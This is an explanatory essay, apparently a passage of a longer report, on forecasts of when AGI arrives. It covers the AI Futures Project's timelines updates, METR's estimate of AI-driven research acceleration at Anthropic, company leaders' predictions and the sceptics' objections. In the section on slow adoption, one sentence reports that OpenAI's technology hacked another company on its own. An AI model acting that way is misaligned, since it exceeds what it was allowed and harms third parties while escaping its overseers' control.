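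In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic criticized the group's timelines model in detail. The model gave considerable weight to a curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about four, and infinitely many doublings take only 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1). On such a curve the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date however short it is today, so the measurements meant to anchor the forecast hardly affect it.

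Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to correct the write-up. He defended the general shape of the curve, arguing that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, has an infinite time horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point to reach it. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that growth is already faster than exponential. METR found that a plain exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time.

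The authors have since moved some way towards the critic's position. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In their simplest version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. An uplift target is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but current uplift is harder to measure.

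The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing new models that kept to the faster METR trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

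| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An Automated Coder is AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In three months, Lifland went from expecting an Automated Coder in 2030 to expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher, the harder milestone, in 2027. The August forecasts also had wide ranges around their medians, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070.

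The authors also check *AI 2027* against events. In April they judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as the scenario had described, and in August they put the figure at 70% to 90%. By that measure the scenario was too fast, but in Todd's comparison it was much closer than most forecasts of the period.

### From faster research to a date

A report on Anthropic caused the jump in November. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

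Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Speed-ups multiply, so a natural way to take 80% of a doubling is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74. The same calculation turns METR's range into 1.2 to 2.4. A speed-up of 1.7 would be five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Lifland and colleagues had been grading as too fast.

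Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, because better algorithms are only part of progress and researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra estimated the increase needed to double the pace of overall progress. If chips keep improving at their old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before. If researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten, since the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

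Based on this, Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Such AI would comfortably count as AGI. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The authors' own earlier model is a reason for caution about the new estimate. Less than three months before, its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high, and the authors mostly conclude that the model was wrong. Yet one of their methods keeps the model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match the 1.7, which puts the median for a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027. That date comes entirely from futures to which the model had given a very low probability. Their simpler extrapolations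 mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 and deserve more weight, though their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several use the same recent data from Anthropic.

The doubling depends on how METR analysed the benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), if AI accounts for 80% of that 1.4-fold speed-up, its contribution is 1.3, at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. Mowshowitz adds that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump with the release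 of Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace. That interpretation is difficult to support when the unreleased models are included.

Self-reported productivity is even weaker evidence. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* describes a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. A later METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. If the current figure of 12 is inflated, Cotra's calculation loses its most striking confirmation, and extrapolating from uplift gives later dates. METR's estimate of overall progress would still hold, since it starts from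 the models' scores.

Outsiders can't check the rest. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgement deserves some weight because it has seen the material and took no payment for the assessment, but it is a poor basis for a precise date. Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. That makes 2027 a serious possibility, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as the expected date.

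Some people who have worked with the same trends give much later dates. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in the spring of 2025, expected full automation of remote work in about 2045. He doubted that automated researchers could speed up progress for long without a matching increase in compute for experiments. His forecast predates the 2026 results, and METR reported no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part of the report most relevant to Erdil's objection.

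A deliberate slowdown would push all of these dates back, and the length of the delay would depend on what stops. If every leading company halted both training and research for a year, the delay would be about a year. If they postponed only their largest training runs, researchers could keep improving algorithms with existing models and make up much of the lost time when training resumed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which they hope would prevent the events they forecast for 2027.

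## What company leaders and sceptics expect, and their reasons

The heads of AI companies can see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders can't check. They also raise money by telling investors what those models will become.

| Person | Date and occasion | Prediction | Earlier statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | December 2026, a16z podcast | The world is "on the eve of the singularity"; no year | AGI by 2026 (August 2026) |
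| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | AI equal to "a country of geniuses": about 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten | Two to three years (January 2025) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026, *Wall Street Journal* | AGI in two to three years | Three to five years (June 2026) |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025, the company's podcast | 50% chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks people typically can | Also 2028 (2011) |
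| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | October 2025, earnings call | No date; Meta is building for the most optimistic forecasts of superintelligence | Superintelligence "now in sight" (July 2025) |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX | January 2026, Davos | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2026, or in 2027 | By the end of 2025 (2024) |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | August 2025, Ai4 conference | AGI in 5 to 20 years | 30 to 50 years (before 2023) |
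| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | February 2026, *International AI Safety Report* | No date; AI that matches humans at cognitive tasks by 2030 is plausible | 5 to 20 years (2023) |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | October 2024, Hudson Forum | Human-level AI will take years, "if not a decade" | At least a decade, probably much more (March 2024) |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | December 2025, his newsletter | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | None by 2029 (2022) |

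Five of these statements predate 2026, so they take no account of the year's results in mathematics and software.

Hassabis has moved his date the most in 2026. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, then estimated three to five years in June and two to three in October. Between June and October, the near end of his range moved from mid-2029 to late 2028, and the far end moved more, from mid-2031 to late 2029. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports that Hassabis gave longer ranges in February and describes a test he proposes for AGI: train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly any human could pass this test, so it demands much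 more than his definition does.

Altman's statements are difficult to turn into a date. *OpenAI's Secretive Astra AI Can Work for Days and Invent New Knowledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that he predicted AGI by 2026. In July he said that the singularity, the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, had already arrived, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026). By December he was saying it was still to come, according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), which reports that he also said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

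Musk's predicted date has stayed one or two years away. In early 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, he and Amodei both thought AI could surpass human intelligence by 2026. In July 2026, 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* reported that Musk expects AGI "next year". The article may be repeating old remarks, since it also reports Jensen Huang saying AGI is five years away, which he said in 2024. Amodei's current range is early 2027 to early 2029.

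### How much a leader's word is worth

Leaders have done well at predicting what their own companies would build next. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes two goals that OpenAI set in 2025. The nearer goal was a system with the skills of a research intern by September 2026. OpenAI announced that system on schedule, though it judged the result itself and later reported weaker results. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote in 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights, and the theorems of 2026 bear that out. Inside knowledge helps most with forecasts about products a company is already building. It helps much less with forecasts about AGI, which may depend on problems that no company has solved.

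Company leaders have a clear commercial motive for saying that AGI has arrived. OpenAI's Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" at a briefing for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, but conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. OpenAI previously had a reason to use the term carefully, because it had contractual consequences until the company renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft.

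Company leaders sometimes say things that don't suit their investors. In December Altman called for limits on how fast AI may improve itself, although such limits might also protect OpenAI from newer rivals. Zuckerberg argues that a company that builds too little computing capacity will lose its place if superintelligence comes early. That is a reason to spend even if an early arrival is unlikely, so his spending should not be read as a forecast. Hinton and Bengio run no company that sells AI, and in 2023 both brought their forecast dates forward by decades, which is better evidence than a chief executive's optimism. In Todd's comparison, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over 18 months, but that is a short period from which to judge a forecast of AGI.

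### Do language models lack a model of the world?

Meta has employed people on both sides of this argument. In June 2025 Zuckerberg paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, thought the large language models at the centre of this effort would never reach human-level intelligence. He told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. He then raised a reported $1 billion for his own company, AMI, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

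LeCun's first premise is that text holds too little information about the world. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received around 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerves, fifty times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a large model. He later lowered his estimate of what the eyes transmit, which brought the two figures much closer together. Neither comparison does much to support the premise, because most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a second earlier, and people born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else.

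His second premise concerns planning. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, and these chances are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, this probability is 37% for a thousand tokens and less than one in 20,000 for ten thousand. LeCun concludes that a system should plan by predicting the results of its actions and choosing the best sequence, instead of producing an answer one token at a time.

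AMI is building "world models" to do this. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns from video by predicting an abstract description of what comes next rather than every pixel, since details like the movement of leaves are unpredictable and irrelevant. To act, the system generates several sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, and picks the one that ends closest to its goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data. A robot arm using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings with a success rate of 65% to 80%. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported the approach's aim but found current models brittle.

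The evidence in 2026 counts against the premise about planning. Models now complete software tasks that take people 27 hours, which would be nearly impossible if they couldn't recover from mistakes. They notice mistakes and go back to fix them, so errors are neither independent nor final. Mistakes are easier to catch in code and proofs, because a program can be run and a proof checker rejects a false step, whereas a robot that drops a glass can't undo it. The premise about the physical world has held up better, given the visual failures that Kelly and colleagues found with Humanity's First Exam and the limits of current robots. It is a strong reason to expect a long wait for HLMI, which includes physical work, but a weaker reason to expect one for AGI.

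In March 2024 LeCun said human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, but seven months later he spoke of years, "if not a decade", which is not an especially late date. His rivals are also hedging, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta are all working on world models or on video models that learn physics, according to 商傳媒. If LeCun is right about the method, the companies that forecast early dates may not be far behind him in developing it.

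Many researchers shared his doubts about scaling. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. The question covered only current approaches and set no deadline, so a respondent who expected a new method to produce AGI by 2030 could still answer "very unlikely". It also didn't define "current approaches". Today's models rely on far more reinforcement learning than those the respondents knew. Progress in 2026 is evidence against the majority view if that change counts as scaling, but not if it counts as a new approach.

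### Learning on the job

Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that the missing ability is continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after training. A model's internal settings normally stay fixed once training ends, so it forgets what a user has taught it unless somebody writes it down. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and writing instructions for the next complete beginner. Nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions were. Employees are valuable largely because they pick up background knowledge and learn from small failures. Patel gave AI an even chance of doing this as well as people by 2032.

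Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and gave the same weakness as one reason. A month earlier, Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, had gone further. He argued that a system trained to imitate text has no goal in the world, so it can't find out from the consequences whether it acted well. On this view, AI has to learn from experience from the start, and adding memory to a language model won't be enough. But Sutton has never been a sceptic about dates, and in talks in the 2010s he gave human-level AI a 25% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040.

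Amodei, also speaking to Patel, replied that models may not need this ability. A broadly trained model that can read millions of words at once could take in months of a company's documents before starting a task, and so gain much of what an employee learns over the same period. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles give this some support. It did far better with software that preserved its reasoning between steps, which suggests that notes can partly substitute for memory. In December, Altman pointed to startups in which two or three founders direct a huge number of AI agents, which Sanders reports he considered impossible at that scale a year earlier. Founders in such a company still have to keep track of information the agents don't retain.

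In October 2025 Karpathy thought AI agents were years from being useful colleagues, but in February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since. That improvement did not come from continual learning. Yet OpenAI's agents still do much worse on the company's own research than METR's tests would suggest, and one explanation is that internal work depends on knowledge that a newcomer lacks. The argument about continual learning is a good reason to expect AI to replace experienced staff later than it matches them on self-contained tasks, but it is less clear that it delays AGI itself.

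### Do high scores mislead?

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks imitate patterns in their training data and fail unpredictably outside them. In May 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Other people raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk never accepted. Musk would have won if AI could do three of five tasks: explain what is happening in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

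Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, did accept a bet with Marcus in December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, while Marcus would give $2,000. With a year left, AI has made great progress on several of the tasks, including coding, learning new games and formalising proofs. But three of the tasks are to produce books, screenplays and discoveries of Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel calibre, all with little or no human involvement. Even if AI does the other seven, it must do at least one of these three for Brundage to win. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not count, because people supplied the initial strategy. Most humans couldn't do any of the three either, so Marcus could win even if AGI already exists by then.

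Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a more careful version of the argument. She argues that people who pass an exam can usually do related things, but a machine may pass for other reasons. She and Martha Lewis tested this in 2024 by giving people and GPT models letter puzzles (if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?), then repeating them with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, while the models did markedly worse. In later work, Mitchell and colleagues found that a reasoning model could match human accuracy on visual puzzles written out as text, but its explanations relied on accidental features of the puzzles more often than people's did.

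Companies have given sceptics more reasons to distrust them. LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results for Meta's Llama 4 model were "fudged a little bit", because Meta had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks.

The results of 2026 make it harder to maintain Marcus and Mitchell's complaint that the best models only imitate. A model can't find a machine-checked proof of a famous conjecture by recalling the answer, because there was no answer to recall, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles chosen to be unfamiliar. Their complaint about reliability holds up better, since the same models still make mistakes on simple visual questions that few people would make. For an employer, such unexpected errors may be worse than a low average score.

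### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the dispute over dates mostly doesn't matter. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates advances in AI methods from the products built on them, the first use of those products, and their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Developers have to find out what goes wrong in real use, regulators have to give approval, and organisations have to rearrange their work, as factories did for electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformation to take decades, and argued in a companion essay that AGI is not a milestone because reaching it would not lead to abrupt change. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

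Medicine fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Sanders reports that Insilico Medicine gave its AI-designed lung drug to the first patient in a new trial in September 2026. The trial is due to include 320 patients and last 52 weeks, which better models won't shorten. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis runs alongside DeepMind, was founded in 2021 and was still planning its first human trial for the end of 2026, according to 澎湃新闻. Todd's finding that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment also fits their account, though most forecasters expected the same.

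The date can still matter, because some effects of AI don't depend on adoption. The companies that build the models also do AI research, and they can use a new system for it the day it works. ABC News reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own, which didn't require anyone to buy the system or redesign a workplace. People responsible for security need to know when the capability will exist, though an economist studying wages can reasonably care more about adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

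### Two refusals to give a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AGI to arrive soon, and to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods, but he won't say when. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he pointed out that even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge how near it is. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Three years before Enrico Fermi produced a chain reaction in uranium, he was 90% sure it was impossible. In 2021 Yudkowsky added that putting his intuitions into numbers would make them worse. His 2025 book with Nate Soares compares the problem to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt without being able to predict the path of each molecule.

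"Soon" is still a forecast, because it rules out most of the second half of the century. The length of tasks that models can complete has also grown regularly enough to predict roughly what they will do a year ahead, so the timing isn't wholly unpredictable. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for the last step, because we can't tell from a trend how much ability is enough, and Wright and Fermi misjudged this.

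Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, refuse to give a forecast because they reject the question. They co-wrote a 2021 paper that described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together without reference to meaning. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2024 that AGI has no agreed specification, so engineers can't test whether it works or is safe, as they can with a bridge or a drug. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a related case in *The AI Con* (2025). All four think talk of AGI helps companies gain money and power and draws attention away from current harms, such as biased decisions, underpaid data workers and the use of people's writing without consent.

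Brockman's "spiritual concept" supports their point about definitions, as does a remark by an unnamed researcher quoted by 商傳媒, who said that for venture capitalists AGI means whatever values their company at $10 billion. Forecasters can avoid the problem by naming tests, as Metaculus does, or a standard of job performance, as the expert panel does. The charge of distraction is partly testable. In experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. However, the experiments measured public concern, and Bender and Gebru are at least as concerned about how governments and funders spend their time and money.
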